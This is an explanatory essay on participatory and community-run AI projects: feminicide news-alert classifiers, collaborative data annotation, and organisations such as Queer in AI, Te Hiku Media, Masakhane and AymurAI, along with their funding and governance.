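The United Nations estimated that 87,000 women were intentionally killed in 2017, nearly 60 percent of them by partners or relatives. In *News as Data for Activists*, Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues describe official data on such killings as often scant, contested and difficult to obtain. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) recounts how the geophysicist María Salguero used daily press reports to build a public map of killings in Mexico, and how the map showed that official figures were too low.

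Even a regularly published national figure can be hard to interpret. Global Voices' *Brazil* (2026) reports that the Brazilian Public Security Forum counted 1,568 femicides in 2025, an increase of 4.7 percent. More men may have killed women that year, or the police may have classified more killings as femicide.

Researchers call the activists' records "counterdata", data that people collect because the institutions responsible for it have failed to. By 2022, more than 150 groups around the world were collecting it on feminicide. D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues interviewed ten such groups in six countries for *Feminicide and counterdata production* (2022) and found that care, memory and justice were central to their work. The groups' spreadsheets can serve both as memorials and as evidence to put before a government.

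Most of the groups find cases in the news. An activist runs a web search, reads the results and copies the details of each killing into a database. Many of the articles describe other violent crimes, so she spends hours reading about deaths and assaults that she won't record.

### What the word covers

"Femicide" broadly means the killing of women and girls because of their gender. Latin American feminists introduced *feminicidio*, or feminicide, to add the claim that the state allows the killings through negligence, omission or complicity. The word entered law after the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Mexico over the deaths of young women in Ciudad Juárez. Mexico and several other countries adopted it as a legal category, and in 2015 Brazil added it to its criminal code as a form of homicide, according to *Police Narratives of Feminicide Cases in Brazil*.

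People still disagree about which deaths belong in the count. Many groups include murders of trans women, but they record fewer of them, partly because the police and the press often misreport the victim's gender. Salguero calls killings connected with Mexico's drug trade "territorial feminicides", though others might attribute them to organised crime. Some groups count only one kind of killing, such as police killings of Black women in the United States.

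A machine-learning model needs a yes or no for each training example, so somebody has to settle disputed cases before training starts. The researchers in Data Against Feminicide eventually asked whether an article was relevant to the group that would receive it, instead of whether it described a feminicide. This let each group keep its own definition, but it meant one model could no longer serve them all.

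### A filter for the news

In *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, Suresh, Movva and colleagues (2022) describe how researchers and activists built the first tools. Interviews with monitoring groups had shown that irrelevant search results were a common problem. In design sessions with two groups, the researchers and activists settled on a filter that would leave the reading and recording to activists.

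The filter sends its results in a daily email. Each group chooses its search terms, region and news sources, and the system collects matching articles. A model then estimates the probability that each article is relevant, and by default the email includes those that score above 0.75. Activists said it was exhausting to read about the same death repeatedly, so the system clusters articles that seem to describe the same killing. A separate browser extension highlights names, places, ages and dates on a page.

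The researchers trained the first models on small datasets of 399 articles in English, which they labelled with Women Count USA, and 424 in Spanish, which they labelled with Feminicidio Uruguay, Suárez Val's project. They used logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature of a text a weight and turns the total into a probability. Suresh (2023) reports in *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* that the English model correctly classified 84.8 percent of articles left out of training, and the Spanish model 81.6 percent.

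Seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. Each week they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing. Dogan (2022) reports in *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* that the four groups tracking all feminicides in a country or region gave an average rating of 3.86. The average was 2.83 for the group tracking killings of Black women, 2.75 for the one tracking police killings of Black women, and 2.55 for the one tracking missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls. An activist in the last group wrote that she was "actually spending more time than usual" because so many of the articles were irrelevant.

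The team had used feminist methods from the beginning, but its system still failed Black and Indigenous women in the way Crenshaw's work would predict. Both groups that helped label the data tracked killings of women in general, so neither had much reason to notice what the examples left out. Dogan concludes that participatory methods can't fully prevent such failures. Here, they revealed the failure within weeks because the tool's users had a regular way to complain.

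Better training data could solve only part of the problem. Journalists often leave out a victim's race or Indigenous identity, and a filter can't find killings that nobody reported. Bhargava and colleagues also found that the system can't collect stories from many Black and Indigenous news outlets because they publish on Facebook, as PDFs or not online at all.

### Models for particular groups of victims

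Two of the dissatisfied groups agreed to continue. The African American Policy Forum tracks police killings of Black women, and the Sovereign Bodies Institute tracks missing and murdered Indigenous women, girls and two-spirit people (an Indigenous term for some people outside the categories of man and woman). Both sent articles from their own databases as examples of what they wanted.

The models the team trained on these articles found stories on the right general subject but about the wrong cases. The Forum received reports of police killing Black men, or of police investigating crimes committed by others. The Institute received articles about task forces and campaigns. The training data included many relevant articles but few nearly relevant ones, so the models hadn't learned to tell them apart. The team therefore collected more nearly relevant articles, including some from newspaper databases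 of police killings and some that the models had wrongly selected.

It also replaced the single yes-or-no label with two. For the Forum, one label marked police violence and the other marked feminicide. Of 742 articles, 249 had both labels, 168 had only the police violence label, 189 had only the feminicide label and 136 had neither. The researchers then compared three ways of finding articles that should have both labels. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a model ranks relevant articles above irrelevant ones.

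| Model | How it works | Score for the Forum | Score for the Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | One model learns to recognise articles with both labels | 0.881 | 0.894 |
| Hybrid | Two models learn one label each from all the articles, and the system multiplies their probabilities | 0.902 | 0.913 |
| Contextual hybrid | As above, but the feminicide model learns only from articles with the other label | 0.921 | 0.920 |

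The contextual hybrid uses the probability rule P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*), where *A* is police violence and *B* is feminicide. The plain hybrid replaces P(*B* given *A*) with P(*B*), which is correct only if the two are unrelated. They probably aren't, because reporters write about a woman shot by an officer differently from a woman shot by her husband. The scores differ only slightly, though, and with about 700 articles in each dataset, some of the differences could be due to chance.

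The team chose the contextual hybrid for live news, where it did much worse than on the test data. In the tests, 99 of its 100 top-ranked articles for the Forum were relevant. On live news in December 2021, only 12 of the 37 articles it returned for the Forum described police killings of Black women. For the Institute, 17 of 20 articles concerned missing and murdered Indigenous people, but only 10 described a particular case.

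The main reason is that relevant articles made up a third of the Forum's dataset but are extremely rare in the news. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of relevant articles and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of the rest. In the 742-article dataset, it would find 224 relevant articles and raise about one false alarm. Among 10,000 news stories of which 10 are relevant, it would find 9 and raise about 20 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its alerts would be correct.

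Twelve out of 37 was still a large improvement, since the original model had found almost nothing for the Forum in two months. But this comparison can't separate the effect of participation from the effect of more and better-chosen data. The researchers did the December checks themselves, over about two weeks, and didn't report how many killings the system missed. A longer evaluation by the activists was still under way when they published. Because most articles didn't state race, the researchers had no label for it and couldn't measure how well the model did on cases involving Black women.

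### The tools since then

When they wrote their account, Bhargava and colleagues had helped 26 groups set up projects, and the system was processing about 100,000 stories a day. Women Count USA's search matched roughly 15,000 of those stories, and the model forwarded just under 1 percent of the matches. Dawn Wilcox, who runs Women Count USA, wrote after one week that she had found 38 cases from sources she had never seen before.

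The groups depend on infrastructure they don't control. The system gets many of its stories from Media Cloud, an academic archive of online news. When Media Cloud broke down in late 2021, the alerts delivered no stories for more than three months, and activists gradually stopped using the system. The servers belong to researchers at MIT and Northeastern University, who acknowledge they haven't settled who should own and govern the system in the long run.

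The tools have since spread to other places and subjects. Data Against Feminicide publishes a guide for new users in English and Spanish. Five Brazilian organisations have labelled data and tried out models, and the project plans a Swahili model with Femicide Count Kenya. Groups that track mass shootings, anti-trans violence and prosecutions over pregnancy also use the alerts, according to Northeastern University's *counterdata network*.

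### Who labels data

Usually, though, a small team of researchers or engineers writes the categories and instructions for labelling, or annotation. Workers then apply them, often alone, through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many of these workers live in poorer countries and have low pay, little legal protection and no way to tell the engineers that a category makes no sense. Academic projects can involve even fewer people. In *Machine Learning to study the impact of gender-based violence in the news* (2020), one author did all the annotation.

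This arrangement treats competent annotators as interchangeable. But research reviewed in *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people's backgrounds affect the labels they choose, and that disagreements often reveal something the instructions missed. One earlier project brought in people with local experience to interpret gang-related Twitter posts, whose words and emojis outsiders could easily misread.

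Gao and colleagues, who include several Data Against Feminicide researchers, wanted to try another way of labelling on a harder task, assessing how journalists write about killings. The email alerts only have to find the reports. Activists also object to the way they are written, because they often blame the victim, excuse the killer or treat each death as an isolated event. A tool that recognised these habits might help editors avoid them or help activists hold newspapers to account. Building one would first require a dataset of articles in which people had marked good and bad practices.

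### Three workshops and a long tail of labelling

Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, including activists, journalists and researchers. Fifty people attended the first workshop, which was held online in English, Spanish and Portuguese. After short talks about AI, they split into groups of five to ten, read one to three articles each, labelled them and compared their answers. They ended by honouring the victims and doing a breathing exercise, because the material was distressing.

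The researchers had drawn up about twenty categories from journalism guidelines and a team member's earlier research. "Good practices" included using active verbs that assign responsibility to the killer, and giving a helpline number. "Bad practices" included sensational language and needless details about the victim. The researchers presented the list as a draft, and participants soon found problems with it. One group noticed six faults in an article that the facilitator had missed when annotating it as a sample.

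Workshops followed in Spanish in May, with 31 people, and in English in July, with 14. Participants sent in articles from their own regions beforehand and worked in groups of three to five, some led by other participants. They also discussed what tools, if any, they would want. Afterwards, 28 people continued labelling articles individually, each completing between 1 and 60, with an average of 15.5. They had a group chat and a weekly video call, where they could argue about an article or just talk.

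| Stage | Payment |
|---|---|
| First workshop | None |
| Spanish and English workshops, including a preparatory meeting | $60, or $100 for leading a group |
| Individual labelling | $40, plus $50 to $150 for people who labelled at least five articles |

Someone who labelled 60 articles could therefore earn at most $190, or about $3 per article. The researchers chose a base payment because they didn't want to reward only speed and volume, but they set the amounts without consulting participants. They thought asking people about a budget they could hardly change would burden them. Participants knew from the start that they would be paid for this stage, but not how much. Universities had no good system for paying people in so many countries, so some payments came late and researchers sometimes advanced the money. Most feedback about payment was positive, though Gao and colleagues admit that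 unhappy participants may have kept quiet.

The project clearly wasn't participation-washing, since participants changed what the labels meant. Their influence over the money was much weaker.

### What participants changed

Some changes filled obvious gaps. After the first workshop, the team extended the task to photographs and added a category for passive verbs that hide the killer, which are common in Spanish-language reports. Participants in both later workshops wanted to mark articles that dwelt on the killer and neglected the victim. Participants in the European group thought one trial report gave far too much detail about the murder. The label "sensational language" covered the report's tone, but they also needed a label for the amount of detail. They didn't want reporters to cut all the detail, because the same report described a history of threats and stalking that helped to explain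 the crime.

Other changes depended on local knowledge. A group discussing Mexico read an article about a woman who had worked as an escort. One participant noticed that the article portrayed the victim less favorably as it went on, while it first called the suspect a "client" and later a "banker", a word that suggests a powerful man in Mexico. The draft categories covered how reporters treated victims but mostly left out how they flattered suspects, so the group proposed labels for that.

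Translation caused a subtler problem. The English list gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, and Spanish-speaking participants understood it as *crimen pasional*, or crime of passion, a phrase that has long been used to excuse men who kill women. A Spanish-speaking annotator could reasonably mark the phrase as excusing the killer, while an English-speaking annotator following the same instructions would mark it only as sensational.

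Whether to name the victim was an even harder question, because better translation couldn't settle it. Some news organisations print her name to honour her and show that she was a person. Korean media usually leave it out to protect her family's privacy. Naming the dead is taboo among Apache people and some Aboriginal groups in Australia. Any single label for "good practice" would therefore be wrong in some places.

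### Bounded context and tactical consensus

The researchers had hoped to produce one list of categories for everyone. After the first workshop, they decided this was impractical and would erase the differences they had gathered people to discuss. Instead, they chose to "bound" the context, limiting how much of the world a set of categories has to cover. They first divided people by language, then by country or region.

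Most of the Spanish-speaking participants came from Latin America and had enough in common to agree on revised categories. Agreement was much harder in the English workshop, which drew people from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, most of whom spoke English as a second language. They still learned a lot from one another. An Egyptian participant, for example, explained that English-language reports of feminicide in her region tend to be more progressive than Arabic ones, so a dataset in English would give a misleading picture.

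Gao and colleagues aimed for what they call a "tactical consensus", in which people agree on categories that are good enough for a particular purpose and place, and accept that others would need different ones. A Mexican group and a Korean group could each decide whether to mark a victim's name as a fault without having to convince the other.

The idea is useful, but it includes no rule for how small a context should be. Mexico also has divisions of class, religion and language, and splitting a group further leaves fewer people and articles in each part. Auditors similarly run out of cases when they add characteristics. The participants also shared feminist commitments, which made agreement easier. A group that included police officers or tabloid editors would be a harder test of the method.

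### How a majority vote deletes a reading

The usual way to handle disagreement is to give each item to several annotators and keep the most common label. Suppose five people label a report that a man in a poor Caribbean settlement killed a woman with "several machete blows". Three mark the phrase as sensational, and two mark it as "othering", the category for language that presents people as alien or inferior. The dataset then records only "sensational".

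If the same five people label 100 similar reports in the same way, "othering" will appear in none of the final labels, even though two of the five saw it every time. A model trained on those labels will get no information about the minority reading. Hiring more annotators makes the problem worse. If 40 percent of all possible annotators share that reading, it will win about 32 percent of majority votes among five randomly chosen annotators, but only about 15 percent among twenty-five.

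Majority voting is sensible when a question has one right answer. If each of five people independently gets it right 80 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. That makes voting a simple way to remove mistakes from a task like reading handwritten numbers. But a three-to-two vote looks the same whether the two in the minority made a mistake or understood something the others didn't.

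The machete example comes from a discussion in the Spanish workshop, where one participant had marked the phrase as sensational. Another, from Puerto Rico, said that naming the weapon in a poor community can add to its reputation for violence, and that journalists don't treat guns the same way. The first participant then recalled how respectfully the press in Chile had covered killings by wealthy men. She came to see the phrase as othering too, and suggested changing the definition to include such cases.

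| Method | What the dataset would record |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Sensational |
| Keeping every label | Sensational (3), othering (2) |
| Discussion | Both, with a new definition of othering |

In a discussion, unlike a vote, a confident speaker can talk the others out of a good interpretation. In one group, people checked with the journalist before making claims about normal newsroom practice. That was probably wise, but deferring to the journalist could also have kept someone from raising a fair objection to the practice itself.

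Even after discussion, people still reached different answers when they labelled articles alone. Near the end, two participants offered to study these differences and organise a session about them. Gao and colleagues suggest recording annotators' reasons and how confident they are, or training models on the disagreement. They were testing such methods when they published but had no results to report.

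### Cost, scale and the missing comparison

This is an unusually detailed account of how people label data together. Recordings and notes show who objected to a category, why, and what changed. In a feedback survey, participants gave an average of 4.6 out of 5 when asked whether they had learned something relevant to their own work. But they had volunteered, many through an existing network, and the researchers were evaluating their own project.

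Nobody has tested whether the labels are better than ordinary ones. In a fair test, paid platform workers, activists working alone and groups like these would label the same articles, and a model would be trained on each set of labels. Journalists and activists who didn't know which labels each model was trained on could then judge the models' comments on new articles. Without such a test, a sceptic could accept that the workshops improved the categories and still argue that a few experts could have written the new list for ordinary annotators to apply.

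At the published rates, payments to participants total between $4,000 and $10,000, probably a small part of the project's cost. The larger expense was the researchers' time. A task that a platform might finish in a week took months, and holding separate workshops in Spanish and English doubled the organising. The team was still considering whether it could manage one in Portuguese.

The individual stage produced about 430 labelled articles, counting an article once for each person who labelled it. About 400 were enough for the first email filters, which made only one judgment about each article, but a model that recognises twenty kinds of good and bad reporting would need many more. The collection could still be useful for checking a model that someone else had built. Some participants weren't sure they wanted a model at all. They worried that AI would invent facts or make every story sound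 alike, and one hoped that making the dataset would teach people enough about news coverage that nobody would need the tool.

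## Organisations that communities run themselves

The activists in Data Against Feminicide changed what its tools did, but researchers still own the servers and decide what to pay participants. A community can have that control itself by running its own organisation and bringing in outside experts when it wants them. It then has to find the money, staff and computers that a university or company would otherwise supply.

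The organisations below have all tried this, though they differ in what they control.

| | Who decides | Who pays | Who controls the data | What they built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queer in AI | Volunteers, with a smaller circle of core organisers | Mostly corporate sponsors | It holds little beyond surveys of its members | Workshops, grants, a conference guide and a citation checker |
| Te Hiku Media | A trust belonging to five Māori tribes | Government funds, among others | The people and groups who supplied it, as guardians | Speech recognition and transcription in Māori |
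| Masakhane | Researchers and speakers of African languages | Its volunteers at first, later foundations and Google | Mostly nobody, since it publishes openly | Datasets and translation models |
| The Latin American feminist AI network | Project teams and regional coordinators | Mostly a Canadian public agency | It varies by project | Tools for courts, for victims of online abuse and for auditing language models |

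### Queer in AI

Queer in AI is a volunteer organisation for queer people who study or build AI. It grew out of an informal meeting at a machine-learning conference in 2017, and for its first two years it had a president and officers. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), who are organisers of the group, write in *Queer In AI* that it dropped these roles for two reasons. Its members thought no small group could represent people as varied as they were, and prominent queer activists often become targets of harassment.

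Most planning now happens on Slack, a chat service, in the same channel where members introduce themselves and talk about their pets. Anyone who reads about a plan can join in. At the time of the study, 4 of the 49 active channels were private because people discussed personal information there. The group had about 870 members in more than 47 countries.

Queer in AI's best-documented effects are on conferences. When these moved online during the pandemic, some registration systems required people's legal names, which could reveal that someone was transgender, and some chat software blocked the words "queer" and "lesbian". Complaints on Slack led to a guide for conference organisers. Queer in AI also worked with another group to persuade publishers to let authors change their names on old papers, and most AI venues now allow this. Its volunteers wrote a program that checks a paper's citations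 for outdated names, and the Association for Computational Linguistics built it into its publishing system. The guide has had less success, and Ovalle and colleagues describe its adoption as "relatively modest".

The group also helps people pay for graduate school applications, since the fees and tests for one round can cost more than $1,000. Between 2020 and early 2023 it gave 160 applicants a total of about $128,000 and asked for little proof of need. Of the 46 who answered a survey, 40 percent said the money had kept them from skipping groceries or bills. Much of the money went to wealthy universities and testing companies, and the organisers acknowledge that they are helping people through a system they would rather change.

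They also admit that all activities require English and that meetings tend to suit American and European time zones. Organisers report exhaustion, and only people with another income can afford to volunteer for long. Giving up the officers didn't remove the hierarchy either. Core organisers steer the group's work, and newcomers may struggle to see how. The American feminist Jo Freeman described the same problem in women's groups in the early 1970s, in "The Tyranny of Structurelessness". She argued that a group without formal leaders still has informal ones, whom nobody elected and nobody can remove. Queer in AI partly addresses this by limiting its paid administrators to one year and opening the core group to anyone who has been active for a year.

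The study won a best paper award at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The group has continued to run events, including a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. Its income may now be less secure, because in early 2025 several technology companies, including Meta, ended or cut their diversity programmes, an obvious source of money for a group like this.

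### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media began as a radio station in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs to five *iwi*, or Māori tribes, and has decades of recordings of native speakers. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of these recordings, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. According to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, Te Hiku Media set out to automate the work with money from New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund and help from a local company, Dragonfly Data Science.

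A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with exact transcripts. Te Hiku had recordings but few transcripts, so it asked people to read prepared phrases aloud, which gave every new recording a transcript. Staff explained the project to elders first and recorded them at the station, because they most wanted to transcribe elders' speech. But there weren't enough elders, and the recogniser also needed recordings of children and people who had learned Māori as a second language.

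A public campaign solved this quickly. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in 10 days and read over 200,000 phrases, or about 80 each, producing more than 300 hours of speech. Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, describe how Te Hiku used the recordings to train the first speech recogniser for Māori with DeepSpeech, a free program from Mozilla. They attribute the response to trust, which seems right, since a foreign company with the same phrases would have had a hard time getting 2,500 people to read them unpaid.

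National Indigenous Radio Service's *Maori led program shows how AI can keep Indigenous languages alive* puts the recogniser's accuracy at 86 percent. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, puts it at 92 percent and cites *Time* magazine's judgement that it outperforms the big technology companies' attempts. If the higher figure counts words, the recogniser still gets about eight in every hundred wrong. That is good enough for searching an archive or producing a first draft, but a fluent speaker would need to correct the draft before anyone taught from it.

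Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that global companies accept lower standards for Māori pronunciation and build their tools without proficient speakers. In 2024, nine of the eleven people on Te Hiku's data science project were Indigenous.

Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* (*kaitiakitanga* means guardianship), a person or group that uploads a recording for transcription remains its guardian. They may let Te Hiku use it to improve the software if this fits the *tikanga*, or customary practice, that applies to the recording. The speech from the public campaign is under a similar licence, which allows only uses that benefit Māori people. An ordinary open licence would let anyone use the recordings, including a company that wanted to sell Māori lessons to the people who made the recordings.

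The licence binds only people who get their data from Te Hiku, and companies can find Māori speech elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, already covered the language. Te Hiku controls its own archive, but not what AI companies do with the Māori language.

The archive has also attracted partners, including New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, which agreed to supply its old Māori-language broadcasts to help develop the tools. Te Hiku is no longer the only Māori-led effort. Tukaki (2026), in *Māori-Led AI*, reports a new partnership that aims to base AI on tikanga.

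### Masakhane

Masakhane, whose name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu, is a network of researchers and volunteers who have worked on language technology for Africa since 2019. About 2,000 languages are spoken on the continent, and most had no translation software. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto et al., 2020) describes how the network began to build it. The paper's first listed author is ∀, the mathematical symbol for "for all", because the members wanted to credit everyone.

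Its organisers wrote and shared a program that trained a translation model and ran in a web browser. Volunteers each chose a language, ran the program on Google's free computing service and sent in the results. Many had no formal training in the subject. Within about a year the network had published test results for more than 30 languages, and speakers of about a third of those languages had judged the translations.

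Some members also collected new material. One in Namibia held sessions with Damara speakers to record and translate phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at the South African parliament helped extract its public documents from internal systems where they were hard to find.

However, Masakhane trained most of its early models on texts that Jehovah's Witnesses had translated for their magazines and website, one of the few sources with enough text in so many languages. The models did worse on other subjects. Masakhane also didn't own the texts. The owner's terms don't allow researchers to mine them, and Masakhane had no power to keep the collection available when it later disappeared from public download.

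Its members then created more of the data themselves. In 2021 they published news articles in ten languages, in which native speakers had marked the names of people, places and organisations. The following year, a group led by David Adelani translated news into 16 languages and found that a few thousand good translations were enough to improve a large existing model considerably. This is encouraging for small organisations, since volunteers can produce a few thousand sentences but not a few million. However, the approach depends on a larger organisation having trained the original model.

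Masakhane has generally published its datasets for anyone to use, which helps African students and start-ups but also foreign companies. Lawyers and researchers in Africa have since written the Nwulite Obodo licence, which gives users in developing countries easier terms than users elsewhere. The licence is a compromise between Masakhane's openness and Te Hiku's guardianship, and it will work only if someone can afford to enforce it.

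The network now has a funded branch, the Masakhane African Languages Hub. In 2025 Google promised the hub $3 million for tools in more than 40 languages. The money would pay for far more work than volunteers could do, and it comes from a company that also sells translation and speech products.

### The Latin American feminist AI network

The A+ Alliance, a coalition of feminist technologists, academics and activists, started its Feminist AI Research Network in 2020 with money from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). The network had regional centres in Latin America, Southeast Asia, and the Middle East and North Africa. Teams first wrote a paper about a local problem, then designed a prototype with the people affected, then tested it with a public body or other partner. Each stage took six months.

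Molina Cordero (2024), in *TEC colaboró en iniciativa global para el desarrollo de inteligencia artificial feminista*, reports that the feminist AI initiative received 51 applications from 17 countries and had C$2 million to spend. A+ Alliance's *FAIR Executive Summary 2021 2024* (2025) lists four projects that reached a prototype and five that went on to a pilot. The Latin American projects include a guide to building AI, a chatbot and a tool for courts.

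*Towards a feminist framework for AI development* presents a guide that Guerra wrote after interviewing seven women who worked in AI or data science in Latin America. One of them, the Argentine computer scientist Luciana Benotti, observed that Latin Americans use language software constantly, but few of them help to build it and it represents their languages and accents poorly. In Guerra's guide, a community works out what it needs and then considers whether AI is the best way to provide it, before anyone chooses a method. In the Cape Town workshops, the researchers had settled in advance whether AI was the best way.

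AymurAI, the court tool, came from DataGénero, a feminist organisation in Argentina, and Criminal Court No. 10 in Buenos Aires. Court rulings describe a great deal of violence against women and LGBTI people, but in long documents full of private details, so nobody could count or compare the cases. The program works in four steps:

1. A court employee opens a ruling in the program.
2. The program looks for relevant details. As IRCAI's *AymurAI* explains, it uses two techniques. Named entity recognition is a form of machine learning that picks out things like people and places from the words around them. Regular expressions are fixed patterns, which suit details that always look alike, such as dates or case numbers.
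3. The employee checks and corrects the results.
4. The court publishes the details as open data, without anything that would identify the people involved. The program can also black out names in the full ruling so that the court can publish that too.

By 2025, courts in Argentina and Costa Rica were using a program called AymurAI. It doesn't use a large language model, and sensitive data never leaves the court or goes online, according to Digital Futures' *AI with a Purpose* (2025). The code is open, but the rulings used to train the program are not. A+ Alliance's *Aymur AI* describes a set of invented rulings that other developers can train on instead.

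The A+ Alliance calls AymurAI's accuracy "great" but gives no figure. The more serious limit is that rulings cover only violence that someone reported and a court considered. It is unclear how far AymurAI counts as community-led. Feminists designed it and chose the problem, which is unusual for court software, but the court decides whether to use it and what to publish, and the women in the rulings have no say.

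E.D.I.A., another Argentine project, lets people who know about discrimination examine language models without writing code. A user can enter two versions of a sentence, one about a woman and one about a man, and see which the model rates as more likely. If "he is a surgeon" and "she is a nurse" score higher than the same sentences with the genders swapped, the user has found a stereotype. Users can also test insults or assumptions that are familiar in Córdoba but that an engineer in California is unlikely to think of. The tool only finds problems, and the company that owns the model still decides whether to fix them.

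IDRC's funding ended in 2024, and the A+ Alliance now describes the global network in the past tense. The Latin American part has continued, and it met in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025. El Salto's *Contra la lógica de Silicon Valley, inteligencia artificial feminista* (2026) presents it as proof that communities can develop tools by and for themselves.

### Who may speak for a community?

A community-run organisation can still misrepresent some of its members. Half of the 252 people who answered Queer in AI's survey in 2021–22 were white, and 64 percent of members worked or studied in academia. Most of them know more about being queer at a conference than about being queer and poor in a country that criminalises queer people.

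Queer in AI has refused to act as the queer community's representative. In 2022 a language technology conference, EMNLP, took place in Abu Dhabi, where the law endangers queer people. Its organisers wanted Queer in AI to approve their safety measures. The group refused, partly because approval would have meant speaking for the entire community, including trans people who faced different risks.

This was principled, but it had a drawback. The philosopher Linda Alcoff argued in "The Problem of Speaking for Others" (1991) that declining to speak for people isn't neutral, because silence also affects what happens to them. The conference went ahead, and its organisers could do without advice from any queer group or look for a more obliging group. Alcoff suggests judging each case by whether speakers are accountable to the people they speak for, and by the likely effects of their speaking.

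Te Hiku is in a stronger position because the iwi (tribes) it belongs to existed long before it did and have their own ways of settling disputes. But it belongs to five of them, and Māori customs and dialects differ between iwi. *Whakarongo*, "to listen", is *hakarongo* in the Ngāpuhi dialect and *w'akarongo* in Taranaki. With a single synthetic voice, schoolchildren everywhere would learn to treat one version as correct.

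Researchers led by Te Taka Keegan are trying to avoid this by giving each iwi the means to make its own synthetic voice. 1News' *What is real?* (2025) quotes him as saying that the project supports Te Hiku's work. Making a voice for each iwi is practical because a synthetic voice has to imitate only one speaker, whereas a speech recogniser has to understand everyone. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the researchers used less than eight hours of good recordings, when developers usually recommend hundreds. They adapted an existing set of Māori pronunciation rules, so the program didn't have to learn how to pronounce every spelling from the recordings.

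Dividing a project works when the parts can stand alone. Ovalle and colleagues propose something similar for organisations, because no single one can include everybody and several with different structures may reach more people. Division doesn't work for a decision that everyone has to share. For example, a conference has one set of safety rules, and an archive can't both sell a recording and keep it private.

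The difficulty grows with the size of the group. Guerra writes that there is no single feminist project even within Latin America. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 people who work on AI ethics and who disagreed about what "Global South" means. Some meant a set of regions, and others meant any place with a colonial past. Someone who claims to speak for the Global South may therefore claim to represent people who don't know they belong to it.

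How much authority an organisation needs depends on what it does. Queer in AI can give a student money for an exam without representing anyone. Te Hiku needs the consent of the people whose voice recordings it holds, and it can ask most of them. No volunteer group has a mandate to approve safety measures on behalf of strangers, but it could still publish its members' concerns under their own names, which would inform the organisers without authorising the measures.

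### Volunteers, donors and other people's computers

Community organisations that work outside a company's design process can still depend on its money. Queer in AI received $96,711 in 2022 and spent slightly more than that. About 81 percent of the income came from corporate sponsors, who got recruiting booths and access to members' CVs. The group has turned sponsors down on ethical grounds. In 2021 it and Black in AI, a similar organisation, jointly dropped Google, which cost Queer in AI $20,000 a year, equal to about a fifth of its 2022 income. The decision shows that sponsors didn't control the group, though a group can't afford to give up that much money often.

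Public funders have fewer commercial interests but require more paperwork. *Challenges and results of aiding in the construction of a Feminist AI* (Estrada, Sanabria and colleagues) describes the problems the Costa Rica Institute of Technology had in managing the feminist network's grant. The budget was in Costa Rican colones, the money arrived in Canadian dollars, and most payments went out in US dollars. The funder, IDRC, changed its instructions on exchange rates, so staff had to recalculate three years of transactions. Costa Rican law required contracts in Spanish, which delayed projects elsewhere. IDRC also held back the last 15 percent of the grant until it had approved the final report, so the institute had to borrow to cover it.

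Each delay affected the project teams, who received half their money at the start and half on completion. A university can wait three months for a transfer more easily than a small women's organisation can. Estrada and colleagues recommend hiring an auditor early, using one currency and keeping at least 10 percent of the budget in reserve. Queer in AI had similar trouble paying people abroad because PayPal works badly in China, India and many African countries.

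Computing power is the third form of dependence. Masakhane's first volunteers trained their models on Google's computers, and Te Hiku used Mozilla's DeepSpeech software. Mozilla later stopped developing DeepSpeech, but Te Hiku could continue with tools from the chip maker NVIDIA because it had kept its recordings. Software and computers are easier to replace than 300 hours of recorded speech, so a community that can own only one of these should probably choose its data.

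Another response is to use smaller systems that need less computing power. AymurAI runs on a court's own computer, and the program Keegan's team chose for its Māori voice works offline, so neither needs a data centre. But small models suit narrow tasks, and people increasingly want assistants that can discuss any subject. IDRC's *Feminist AI Research Network* describes SOF+IA, a Chilean chatbot that tells people how to report online abuse and whether the police might act on it. It uses generative AI, which is much harder for a small organisation to build for itself.

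### The case for a feminist AI stack

Some feminists conclude that communities will have to control more of the underlying technology. Engineers call the layers of technology on which a program depends its "stack". For an AI chatbot, these include the electricity, the chips, the data centre, the cloud service that rents it out, the data and the model. In *From Pipe Dream to Pipelines* (Bot Populi, October 2026), Aditi Pillai argues for a feminist stack in the Global South. She thinks that feminist AI projects have concentrated on the upper layers, such as data and design, and that this is bound to fail in poorer countries, where foreign companies own the rest. Her feminist stack would also cover energy grids, the ownership of computing power, intellectual property and international trade law.

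Pillai begins with a story from the British scholar Alison Adam, who was once asked how a fighter plane designed by a feminist would be different. Adam's first thought was that feminists don't design fighter planes. She then recognised that this answer gives up any influence over the technology when refusing it isn't a real option. Pillai thinks most people in the Global South have no real option to refuse AI. Kamran (2026), however, in *For AI to work for us, it will have to stop*, describes starting to doubt whether an ethical and feminist AI is possible.

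In a related proposal, which the Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarises, Trebor Scholz and Mark Esposito call for workers, communities, cooperatives and public institutions to own the infrastructure "layer by layer". They argue that a democratic AI can't simply run on infrastructure rented from the companies it is meant to oppose. Te Hiku has used other people's tools without giving up its recordings, which is evidence against the strongest form of this claim. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that an organisation renting all its infrastructure can survive only as long as the owners allow it.

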